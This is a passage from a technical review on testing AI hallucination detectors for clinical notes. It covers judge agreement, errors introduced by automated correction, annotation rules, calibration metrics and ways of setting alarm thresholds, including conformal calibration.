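Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. As *Beyond kappa* explains, p_e is calculated by multiplying the two judges' shares for each verdict and adding the products. The detector flagged 66.9% of the sample and the second judge 43.5%, so by chance they would both flag 29.1% of claims and both pass 18.7%, which makes p_e 0.478. Kappa is then (0.742 − 0.478) / (1 − 0.478) = 0.505. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.41 to 0.60 is by convention "moderate".

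Kappa is hard to compare between studies because it depends on how common each verdict is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all the eyes fell into one category, and 0.77 when the same number of agreements was split evenly between two categories. Similarly, four physicians who rated verdicts for Vladika and colleagues all agreed in 85% of cases, yet their kappa, in a version for several raters, was 0.16.

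The detector flagged two-thirds of the claims in the cardiology sample, but the study's totals suggest that it flagged only about 4% of all the claims it checked. Reweighting the sample to match that 4% rate raises agreement between the detector and the second judge to about 95% but leaves kappa at about 0.48. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% agreement even though the second judge rejected more than a third of the detector's flags.

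The second judge confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations, but also 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had labelled verifier errors. Either two models made the same mistake 113 times, or the audit mislabelled some of these claims. The clinician checked every candidate for the "true hallucination" class and moved three of 62 distinct claims out of it, but the paper describes no similar check of the verifier errors. If all 113 were hallucinations, overall precision would rise from 47% to 66%.

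The second judge was also not fully independent. It was the model that had written the answers, so it might share their mistakes. It received the same passages as the detector, so missing evidence could mislead both.

### How correction turns a false alarm into an error

Suppose an answer correctly says 50 mm, and the detector flags it because of the passage about other patients. The rewriting model receives the claim, the detector's one-sentence reason ("the guideline gives 45 mm") and an instruction to fix the problem, so it changes the figure to 45 mm. The next check may retrieve the same passage, find that the numbers match, and return "supported". The system then stops, having introduced an error into a correct answer.

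Rewriting ended with no flags left in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases. As the example shows, that proves only that the detector had stopped objecting. The audit followed each distinct claim to see what had happened to it:

| Outcome | True hallucinations (59) | Verifier errors (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to something defensible | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong by rewriting | 4 | 15 |
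| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The system fixed 38 hallucinations and turned 15 correct claims into errors. It also weakened 17 correct claims, which is safer but makes the answer less useful.

After the last round, 76 flagged claims remained in the final answers. Of these, 27 were false alarms and 49 were errors, 17 of which (35%) were introduced by correction. The true number introduced by correction may be higher, because this count includes only claims that the detector was still flagging and so would leave out the 45 mm in the example.

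Vladika and colleagues accepted more false alarms to increase sensitivity, reasoning that the rewriting stage could dismiss them. In their tests it usually did, but 17% of the false alarms on real cancer cases led to errors. Overall, correction improved 8% to 50% of answers, depending on the question set, and made up to 8% of them worse.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, derive a rule for when correction is worthwhile. They worked on financial questions, but the arithmetic also applies to flagged clinical claims. Let f be the share of wrong claims that correction fixes, and d the share of correct claims that it breaks. Correction does more good than harm if the share of claims that are wrong to begin with is above

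d / (f + d)

In the cardiology study, f is 38 out of 59 (64%) and d is 15 out of 75 (20%), so the break-even point is 24%. Of the 134 distinct claims in these two classes, 44% were wrong, so correction was worthwhile if a new error is no worse than an old one. If one new error counts as much as three old ones, the break-even point rises to 48% and correction does more harm than good. A hospital could reasonably give new errors that much weight, since a reader may trust an answer more once a system has "corrected" it.

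The margin can be much smaller when a model rechecks a whole answer. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a general instruction to check and revise recovered 8.1% of the content that was missing or wrong and damaged 6.7% of what was right. At those rates, revision does more good than harm only when at least 45% of the required content is missing or wrong. Their own method leaves an answer alone unless repair seems likely to help, and then limits which part the model may change. It recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%, which lowers that threshold to about 13%.

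### Errors among the accepted claims

Auditing only the flagged claims doesn't reveal the unsupported claims that the detector missed. To estimate how many it missed, the clinician reviewed 100 of the 300 "supported" claims that the second judge had also seen. The clinician did not know either model's verdict. The sample included all 11 claims that the second judge had disputed and 89 chosen at random from the other 289.

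Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, as were two of the 89 others. Simply adding these up gives 5 out of 100, but that is too high because the disputed claims are overrepresented. They make up 11% of the reviewed claims and only 3.7% of the 300. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 corrects for this:

(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2%

The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. It is wide because the estimate is based on five errors, two of which are the same mistake in different answers (a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170). The other three are a blood-pressure target that wrongly excluded 130, a recommendation with too strong a grade, and exercise advice that covered too many patients. All five are near misses like the ones the detector caught.

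The detector had labelled every claim in this sample "supported", so the estimate doesn't cover claims that it labelled "not addressed" and also let through. The clinician judged whether each claim was clinically correct, so a true statement with no basis in the guideline would have passed.

### Recalculating the headline results

Masimov and colleagues apply the 3.2% error rate to 14,274 accepted claims and estimate that 452 are wrong, with a range of 95 to 963. This changes several of the study's main results.

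The recall figures are based only on the 59 hallucinations that the detector flagged at least once, so the four set-ups together caught all 59 by definition. If the estimated misses are included, the first pass flagged 284 of about 736 wrong claims, a sensitivity of 39%. Given the interval for the misses, the sensitivity could be anywhere between 23% and 75%.

The paper also concludes that the system reduced hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 to 32, but this compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Those 32 answers contained 49 wrong claims, so the reduction was about sixfold. This excludes the errors that the detector never flagged. If rewriting left those unchanged, the total number of errors fell from about 736 to 501, or by roughly a third, with an interval of 19% to 62%.

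The 32 answers with known errors are 1.7% of the 1,920, but that is much too low an estimate of how often a reader would meet an error. If the 452 missed errors were all in different answers, about 24% of answers would contain one. The real figure is probably lower, because some answers would have several.

These findings all depend on the judgement of one clinician, Rufana Baghirli, the study's second author. She approved the questions, confirmed the true hallucinations and reviewed the accepted claims, so we don't know how often another doctor would have disagreed. Changing her verdict on one of the 89 randomly chosen claims would change the miss rate by about a percentage point, or about 155 claims in the projection. The team has published the data, so a second clinician could label the same 100 claims without rerunning the system.

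## What should a detector be tested against before use?

In the cardiology study, the detector's precision depended on whether flags on outdated and American advice counted as correct. A hospital therefore has to write down what its clinicians should label as an error before it tests a detector. Their labels are the reference standard for every later figure.

### Which sources count

Checking statements against a single document takes the least work. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) describes this approach for summaries written for patients. Annotators treated one text, the account of the hospital stay, as the only source of facts about the patient, because the researchers could not expect them to read every note and table in the record. The annotators accepted general advice, such as a reminder to take medicines as prescribed, even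 when it was not in the text.

Annotators and the detector need the same sources. Suppose the detector searches more widely, finds a penicillin allergy in a 2019 letter and passes the claim. An annotator who never saw the letter will have labelled the claim unsupported, so the test will wrongly record a miss.

### Is a reasonable inference an error?

Clinical notes contain conclusions that nobody says aloud. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured hallucination rate can change almost fourfold depending on whether those conclusions count as errors. In the study, a language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 anonymised consultations, covering what the patient reported (subjective), what the doctor found (objective), the assessment and the plan.

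A judge with strict instructions flagged every claim that nobody had stated outright, which gave a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. A lenient version also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. Its rate was 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

In one consultation, a patient had burning stomach pain after meals and had taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stopped the ibuprofen, prescribed a drug to protect the stomach lining and ordered a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers, but never named a diagnosis. The two judges disagreed on these claims, among others:

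| Claim | What the conversation contains | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea without emesis | Some nausea, no vomiting | Flags | Passes |
| Takes lisinopril | Takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Flags | Passes |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms and tests that point to it | Flags | Passes |
| Alert, in no acute distress | An examination of the abdomen | Flags | Passes |
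| Consider referral to a gastroenterologist if symptoms persist | Nothing about a referral | Flags | Passes |

The first two flags are mistakes. "Emesis" means vomiting, and a strict rule about inference can still allow translation between medical and everyday terms. Vachhani and colleagues don't report how many of the extra flags were of this kind, so the 35.2% probably overstates the drawback of a sensible strict rule.

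The strongest case for leniency is an inferred diagnosis. Doctors expect an assessment to name the likely disease, and they will learn to ignore flags if a detector flags it every time. Vachhani and colleagues also worry that if developers penalise such inferences, models will omit them and produce notes that match the transcript but are clinically incomplete.

The referral is a good argument for strictness. It is sound medicine, but it records something that never came up in the visit, as does the kidney disease claim in the losartan note. "Alert, in no acute distress" has a similar problem, because the lenient instructions allow it if the patient's vital signs are normal, but the printed conversation contains no vital signs. More generally, language models tend to invent things that sound plausible, so a judge that accepts whatever is medically plausible will pass many of these inventions.

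The similar rates don't show that the lenient judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. In the CliniCIRCA study, the totals of dating errors were also similar despite many misses. Vachhani and colleagues, who work for the documentation company Augnito, do not report claim-by-claim agreement. They also gave the lenient judge a database of medical terms and drug names, so the change can't be attributed to the new instructions alone.

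Their printed example gives further reason for doubt. They credit both judges with catching an invented family history of colorectal cancer and an invented sulfonamide allergy, but neither claim appears in the printed note. The note does contain an unsupported "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years.

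Other researchers define hallucination differently. Ye and colleagues define it as a statement that contradicts the record, so an invented family history would not count if the record didn't mention family history. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) counts inferences as errors.

A hospital can avoid choosing a single rule by having annotators give inferences a separate label, then using the same labels to score the detector under both the strict and lenient rules. The two scores could differ greatly. If the strict judge flagged every claim that the lenient judge did, a detector that flagged exactly the lenient judge's claims would have 100% sensitivity under the lenient rule and 26% under the strict one.

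The strict rule makes more sense for examinations, prescriptions and plans, because these entries record what somebody did or decided. An inferred diagnosis can stay in the note if the clinician can see that it is an inference. Sun and Sun (2026), in *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To*, similarly recommend that clinical interfaces keep retrieved evidence separate from inference.

### How serious is the error?

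Each unsupported claim also needs a severity grade, preferably based on what could happen to the patient, as in the scale that Asgari and colleagues used. BN and colleagues instead counted errors on every topic except age and sex as high severity. This rule is quick to apply, but it gives a misreported bowel sound the same grade as a tenfold overdose, and it gives an error in a child's age a lower grade even though the dose may depend on it.

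Annotators should grade severity without seeing the detector's verdict. The hospital should keep each annotator's label as well as the final one, because clinicians in the VeriFact study often disagreed about unsupported claims.

### Planted errors are easier to count

Hallucinations are rare, so finding enough of them to test a detector takes a lot of clinicians' time. At the rate Asgari and colleagues measured, clinicians would have to read about 235 notes to find 100 hallucinated sentences. Developers often plant errors instead, so that they know where every error is.

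BN and colleagues planted their hallucinations by changing the source. They started with consultation transcripts and matching notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out facts in a note, such as knee pain, and rewrote the transcript so that nobody mentioned them. The note stayed the same, so those facts became hallucinations. Human medical scribes checked the 570 edited transcripts and had to correct only 428 lines.

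The researchers also collected natural errors. Four language models wrote notes from the transcripts, and clinical scribes labelled each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or free of factual error.

For each detector, the team calculated the correlation between its score and the number of errors in a note. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means the score rises exactly in line with the errors. FENICE, SummaC-ZS and AlignScore are general-purpose detectors. The last two rows describe methods that the team built with Claude.

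| Detector | Planted errors | Natural errors | Natural errors, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| One prompt that asks for the number of errors | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Facts from note and transcript listed, then compared | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

A hospital that chose its detector using only planted errors would have picked FENICE, which was almost useless on natural errors. Comparing two lists of facts did much better on natural errors, but its correlation with the number of errors was still weak at 0.36 (standard deviation 0.11). A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the number of errors.

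A hospital also can't use these figures to estimate how many errors a detector would catch, because a detector can flag the right number of claims but the wrong ones. The team used the absolute value of each correlation, so a score that fell as errors rose would count the same as one that rose with them.

Removing a fact from the transcript mostly creates claims that the transcript no longer addresses. This imitates an invented symptom fairly well, but it doesn't test whether a detector catches a wrong dose or a missing "no". Most of the confirmed hallucinations in the cardiology study were of this second kind, close to the source but wrong in a detail. Planted errors are useful for ruling out a detector with little effort, because one that misses an invented symptom is unlikely to catch a changed dose. A detector that passes still needs to be tested on natural errors from the tool it will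 check.

### Withholding the evidence

A judge might also pass a claim because it sounds right, without using the retrieved passages. Removing the passages is one way to test for this. Gonehal, Wen and Novey did this with models that write summaries in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*. The website of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, has two 2026 entries for the work, with different abstracts and no track named in either, which suggests but doesn't confirm that they are workshop papers.

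They used 119 lung cancer cases from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. Each of four models received identical prompts with and without the evidence for a case, which included pathology, gene activity and clinical data. GPT-4.1-mini judged the resulting claims. The index is the fraction of a model's hallucination that disappears when it gets the evidence:

HDI = (h₀ − h₁) / h₀, where h₀ is the hallucination rate without evidence and h₁ is the rate with it

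With evidence, the models' rates of supported claims were fairly close, from 81.9% to 93.2%. The index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984, and Gonehal and colleagues report that ranking the models' safety by the index reverses the order given by supported-claim rates alone.

Of the two models with separate figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a preview of Gemini 3 Flash both with and without evidence. With evidence, its support rate was 93.2%, compared with 81.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Without evidence, it produced unsupported claims in 64.8% of cases, compared with 91.5%. Because the models' ranking did not change, the inversion is presumably in the index itself.

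A higher index doesn't mean a model is safer, either, and the two hallucination rates it combines are more informative. Suppose model A hallucinates in 90% of cases without evidence and 9% with it, while model B hallucinates in 10% and 5%. Model A has an index of 0.9 and model B only 0.5, even though B hallucinates less in both conditions. Gonehal and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in GPT-5.4-mini, whose index was low because it tended to refuse when it had no evidence.

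Withholding the evidence passages would be a good test of a detector. Without them, the judge should return "not addressed" for every claim about a patient. A harder version supplies passages from another patient of similar age and diagnosis. If the judge still returns "supported", a reviewer needs to check whether the other patient's record contains the same fact. If it doesn't, the judge is relying on what is plausible. Anyone who gives a judge lenient instructions should run this test.

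### Three stages of testing

Published results can help a hospital choose a detector but can't justify using it, because no public dataset has the hospital's own templates, abbreviations and patients. The hospital can test the detector locally in three stages, moving to the next stage only if the results meet limits it set beforehand.

| Stage | Who sees the flags | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
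| Past cases | The test team | Sensitivity and precision by severity, specialty and language; location of cited passages; omissions |
| Silent running beside normal care | The test team, which samples new notes | Flags per note, technical failures, late documents, effects of updates |
| Supervised live use | The treating clinician, with a second person checking the notes | Response to flags, time taken, correct statements removed, errors left in the record |

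For the first stage, the hospital needs recent notes that nobody used to develop or adjust the detector. Annotators mark the passage that shows whether each claim is supported, and the team counts how often the detector cites that passage, including when its verdict is right.

An overall score can hide a failure in one group. Suppose a test contains 180 hallucinations from consultations in English and 20 from consultations in Polish. If the detector catches 171 of the English ones and 10 of the Polish ones, its sensitivity is 90.5% overall but only 50% in Polish. The overall score can also be high when the detector does poorly in one specialty, or when it misses dangerous errors but catches the many trivial ones.

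Omissions need a separate test, which measures the scribe rather than the detector. The team lists the facts in the transcript and checks whether each one is in the note. BN and colleagues already extract facts from both texts, so their method could produce this list. Most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note, so a clinician has to decide which missing facts matter.

### What does a test with no misses prove?

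A detector may catch every hallucination in a test simply because the test was small. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all n hallucinations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a detector catches all 60 major hallucinations in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/60, or 5%, by the rule of three. To bring the limit down to 1%, the detector would need to catch 300 major hallucinations without a miss.

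Asgari and colleagues found about one major hallucination in every five notes, so finding 300 would mean reading about 1,600 notes, or 46,000 sentences. At one minute a sentence, a single reviewer would need over 770 hours. Planting errors would be much quicker, but the limit would then apply only to errors like the planted ones.

The n in the formula is the number of hallucinations, which a supplier can easily obscure by reporting the total number of claims instead. At a hallucination rate of 1.47%, a result of "no misses in 3,000 claims" would cover only about 44 hallucinations, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 7%.

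Checking claims that the detector passed instead measures how many of those claims are unsupported. If a reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors, at most about 1% of all passed claims are unsupported. Without the detector, about 1.5% would have been unsupported, so this result is weak evidence that the detector helps.

The rule also assumes that the errors are independent. The team learns little more from sixty copies of one mistake from the same template than from a single copy. The rule is also inaccurate for very small samples. If a detector catches all six hallucinations in a test, the rule gives an upper limit of 50% on its miss rate, while the exact formula gives 39%. Either way, six hallucinations are far too few to approve a detector for use in another language.

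### From silent running to live use

Tests on past cases usually use complete records, but on a working ward the detector may check a statement before the evidence for it is filed. For example, it may check "blood cultures negative" at 4 p.m., two hours before the laboratory files the result. The verdict "not addressed" is correct at that time but looks like a false alarm once the result is in the record. Running the detector silently on the ward, with its verdicts hidden from clinicians, shows how often this happens and whether the detector keeps up with the number of notes.

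The silent stage also shows what happens when the supplier updates a model or the hospital changes a template. During this stage, the team reviews a random sample of passed claims as well as flagged ones. It will sometimes find a dangerous error in a real patient's note, so it needs an agreed way to alert the treating clinicians immediately, even though the stage is then no longer fully silent.

Supervised live use resembles an early-phase drug trial, a small study that looks for safety problems before a larger one measures benefit. A few clinicians see the flags, and the team studies the clinicians as well as the software. An experienced consultant and a new junior doctor may treat the same flag differently, so the team should record who was using the detector. The trial is too small to show whether the detector reduces harm to patients, and it doesn't necessarily need a comparison group.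 If the supplier changes the model midway, the team should report the results before and after the change separately.

### What a validation report should contain

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, give a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. For a detector test, the most useful ones ask for:

- the languages in the data, and the dates of the oldest and newest texts
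- the model's name and version, its settings, and the date of the test if the model is closed
- the labelling instructions, with examples
- the annotators' backgrounds, how many labelled each dataset, and how often they agreed
- the intended user and the level of human oversight

The checklist sets no pass mark, so a supplier could complete every item for a poor detector. The completed checklist would still make it easier for a buyer to see why the detector was poor.

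*A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* follows the guideline and includes external validation and checks by reviewers. The system judges the quality of clinical trials from passages that a reviewer selects. That is a reasonable way to test its judgments, but a detector has to find its own passages, so a hospital must also test the search and the judgments together.

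Many studies report much less. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to research on kidney medicine and found that prompt and model details were often missing. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies, none of which printed its prompts in full. This gap is serious for a hallucination detector because the judge's prompt contains the rule on inference. A buyer who reads that 9% of claims were hallucinated can't interpret the figure without knowing what the judge was instructed to accept.

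## How should scores be calibrated and the alarm threshold set?

Most detectors give each claim a score and flag the claim if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the score is the judge's stated probability that the claim is unsupported. Before choosing a threshold, a hospital needs to know whether unsupported claims get higher scores than supported ones (ranking), and whether about 30% of the claims that score 0.3 are unsupported (calibration).

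AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks hallucinations above sound claims. A detector that gave every hallucination 0.52 and every sound claim 0.51 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, although its scores would be meaningless as probabilities. In *HalluScan*, the best calibrated of six detectors ranked only fourth by AUROC. Another gave 74% of its outputs a score between 0.9 and 1, whether or not the text contained a hallucination.

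### Measuring calibration

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 claims and clinicians then label them all:

| Judge's score | Claims | Unsupported, according to clinicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 8 (1%) | 1 point |
| 0.30 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 20 points |
| 0.90 | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 points |

For each group of statements, a reliability diagram plots the share that clinicians found unsupported against the judge's score. The points would lie on the diagonal if the judge were well calibrated, but they all lie below it because this judge overstates the risk.

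Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

ECE = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |observed share − average score|

The ECE here is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.063. It looks small even though the claims most likely to be flagged have a calibration gap of 50 points, because those claims are only 5% of the total. When errors are rare, the calibration gaps in the groups near the threshold matter more than the overall ECE.

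The Brier score is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an unsupported claim and 0 for a supported one. Lower is better, and this judge gets 0.052. A detector that gave every claim the average risk of 4.3% would have a better Brier score (0.041) and a better ECE (0), but it would be useless because it couldn't tell unsupported claims from supported ones. Its AUROC would be 0.5, compared with 0.85 for the judge.

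The judge's scores are therefore worth recalibrating. If the hospital replaces 0.02, 0.30 and 0.90 with the observed rates of 1%, 10% and 40%, the ECE on these claims falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.033, while the ranking stays the same. The hospital would then have to check the new values on other claims.

Models with similar Brier scores can also have very different ECEs. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had similar Brier scores for their chosen diagnosis (0.104 and 0.109), but Claude's ECE was three times as high (0.251 against 0.083). ECE can even rise because a model improves. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* describes a model whose average confidence stayed at 0.84 while its F1 rose from 0.819 to 0.986, which left it underconfident.

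### Why stated confidence needs a local check

Models often report high confidence when they are wrong. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained hallucinations. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.725 for Qwen2-VL. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation (at most 0.124) between models' stated certainty and their accuracy, and the models presented 88.4% of their worst-graded errors with high confidence.

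The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words can be somewhat better than its stated confidence. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model had a lower Brier score with these probabilities, though GPT-4o's score was only slightly lower, at 0.09 compared with 0.10.

The direction of the calibration error can also change with the type of document. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract terms such as drug names and symptoms from 1,000 US drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports. The model's confidence, calculated from its word probabilities, was too low on most sections of the drug labels and too high on the X-ray reports, where the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.147. The ECE was 0.018 for all the drug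 labels together but 0.214 for the section on use in children, where 74.3% of the extractions were correct. A hospital that relied on the pooled figure would miss the poor calibration in that section, where mistakes could be especially harmful.

Two standard methods convert raw scores into better probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applied both to detectors that read a model's internal activations as it processes medical statements. Platt scaling reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted a small sample. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on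 the style of language.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) recommends at least 200 calibration cases for isotonic regression. At the rate Asgari and colleagues measured, 200 note sentences would contain about three hallucinations, so a clinic would need far more sentences.

A simpler approach is to count how often clinicians overturn each type of verdict. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, did this for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-5-mini decided whether each change of drugs began a new line of treatment. The researchers grouped similar changes and estimated the chance of error in each group:

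estimated error = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of verdicts reviewed, e is the number overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide such cases. If π is 10% and a clinician overturns the first verdict reviewed, the estimate rises to 28%. If clinicians overturn two of the first 16 verdicts reviewed, the estimate is 12%.

The model had given 96% of its decisions a confidence of 8 or more out of 10, so its scores barely separated good decisions from bad ones. Calibrating on clinicians' decisions lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.278 to 0.058 and the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.093. Clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients to leave no more than 5% with an error, compared with 62.2% when patients were ranked by the model's confidence. These figures come from simulations on patients whom clinicians had already assessed, and all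 the authors work for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. A hospital could try the same method on a detector by grouping claims into types such as doses, negations and diagnoses.

### How rarity affects precision

A detector with the same error rates can be useful in one setting and a nuisance in another. Let r be the share of sentences that are unsupported. Specificity is the share of supported sentences that the detector passes. Then:

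precision = sensitivity × r / (sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r))

At the 1.47% rate of unsupported sentences that Asgari and colleagues reported, 10,000 sentences would include 147 unsupported ones and 9,853 supported ones. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly flag about 118 of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flag about 493 of the supported ones, so only about 19% of its flags would be correct.

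The table compares this with two higher rates, 4.4% and 8.5%, which a Stanford group found in summaries of consultations and of long hospital records. Sensitivity is 80% throughout.

| Unsupported sentences | Correct flags per 10,000 sentences | False alarms at 95% specificity | Precision | False alarms at 99% specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 118 | 493 | 19% | 99 | 54% |
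| 4.4% | 352 | 478 | 42% | 96 | 79% |
| 8.5% | 680 | 458 | 60% | 92 | 88% |

At the lowest rate, raising specificity from 95% to 99% removes four out of five false alarms. A note of 29 sentences, about the average in Asgari and colleagues' study, would have 0.6 flags instead of 1.8.

Detectors with the same overall accuracy can differ in how many hallucinations they miss and how many sound answers they wrongly flag. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested GPT-6 Sol and five cheaper models that return a label and a probability instead of written text. On non-clinical answers with supplied sources, GPT-6 Sol and a model called Perplexity Decider both had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones, while Perplexity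 Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

If those rates held for visit notes, GPT-6 Sol would catch 138 of the 147 hallucinations and raise about 2,800 false alarms. Perplexity Decider would catch 101 and raise about 315. Neither looks attractive at that threshold, and a buyer couldn't see this difference from their identical scores.

The meaning of a calibrated score also depends on how rare unsupported sentences are. Suppose a hospital calibrates its detector on discharge summaries in which 8.5% of sentences are unsupported, then uses it on visit notes where the rate is 1.47%. Even if the detector separates supported from unsupported sentences equally well in both, a visit-note sentence with a score of 50% has only about a 14% chance of being unsupported.

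### Setting the threshold by cost

Let p be the calibrated probability that a claim is unsupported. If the detector passes the claim, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If it flags the claim, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The detector should therefore flag the claim when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

which rearranges to

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

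*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* uses the same formula. A 50% threshold, the default in many detectors, is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is unlikely for any clinical note.

Suppose clinicians decide that missing a wrong drug dose is 199 times as bad as a false alarm. The detector should then flag a dose when its probability of being unsupported exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%. If missing an error about the patient's hobbies is only four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for hobbies is 1/5, or 20%. A statement with a 5% chance of being unsupported would therefore be flagged if it gave a dose but not if it described a hobby.

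The threshold for doses is lower than the 1.47% average risk for all sentences. If doses are wrong about that often, the detector should flag every dose unless there is strong evidence that it is right. To show that a group of doses has a risk below 0.5%, clinicians would have to check about 600 doses from that group without finding an error, by the rule of three. Many hospitals would do better to have someone check every dose and use the detector for everything else.

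### Setting the threshold by miss rate

The cost rule needs trustworthy probabilities. Split conformal calibration needs only a score that tends to be higher for hallucinations, and sets the threshold from examples. The hospital takes n confirmed hallucinations that nobody used to develop the detector, scores them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It also chooses α, the highest miss rate it will accept. The detector then flags every claim that scores at or above the k-th smallest score, where

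k = the integer part of α(n + 1)

Suppose a hospital has 199 confirmed hallucinations and accepts a 5% miss rate. Then k is 10, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If the next hallucination is exchangeable with the 199, meaning that any order of the 200 is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The detector misses it only if its score is below the threshold, which has a probability of at most 10/200, or 5%.

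For a 1% limit, the hospital needs at least 99 confirmed hallucinations. With 98, α(n + 1) is 0.99, which rounds down to k = 0, so the method has to flag every sentence. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinations, the hospital would need to label about 6,700 sentences to find 99.

The conformal guarantee requires only 99 cases, far fewer than the 300 that the rule of three requires for a 1% limit, because it is a weaker guarantee. It holds on average over all the sets of 99 cases that a hospital might have collected, so an individual hospital's threshold can still miss more than 1% of hallucinations in the long run. With continuous scores, the chance of this is 37%, and the chance of missing more than 3% is 5%.

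The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either. A detector that gives some hallucinations very low scores will need a threshold so low that it flags nearly everything.

### What breaks the guarantee

The confirmed hallucinations used for calibration must resemble those in the notes the detector will check. The easiest mistake is to collect them from the detector's past flags. All 59 in the cardiology audit had been flagged at least once, so a threshold based on them would not account for errors the detector never catches. Clinicians have to find the calibration cases by reading whole notes.

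*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) points out that changing the model that writes the text, or the one that splits it into claims, can also break the guarantee. A new specialty brings different errors. A new guideline can contradict claims that were previously supported, and the judge may be worse at recognising these contradictions than the errors in the calibration set.

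The guarantee also holds only on average, so a shift in the mix of patients can invalidate it even if each group stays the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a moderate shift made a single overall threshold exceed the error limit for individual groups in 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each specialty or language would help, but a 1% limit would then require 99 confirmed hallucinations in each.

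Counting each hallucination separately is also a problem when several come from one patient. If a summariser repeats one false diagnosis in 20 sentences about the same patient, those sentences will probably get similar scores, and 99 hallucinations may come from only 30 patients. A safer method counts each patient once, using the lowest-scoring hallucination in that patient's text. The hospital then needs 99 patients whose text contains a hallucination, and the limit applies to the chance of missing at least one hallucination in the text of a new patient of this kind.

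### Tests on medical summaries

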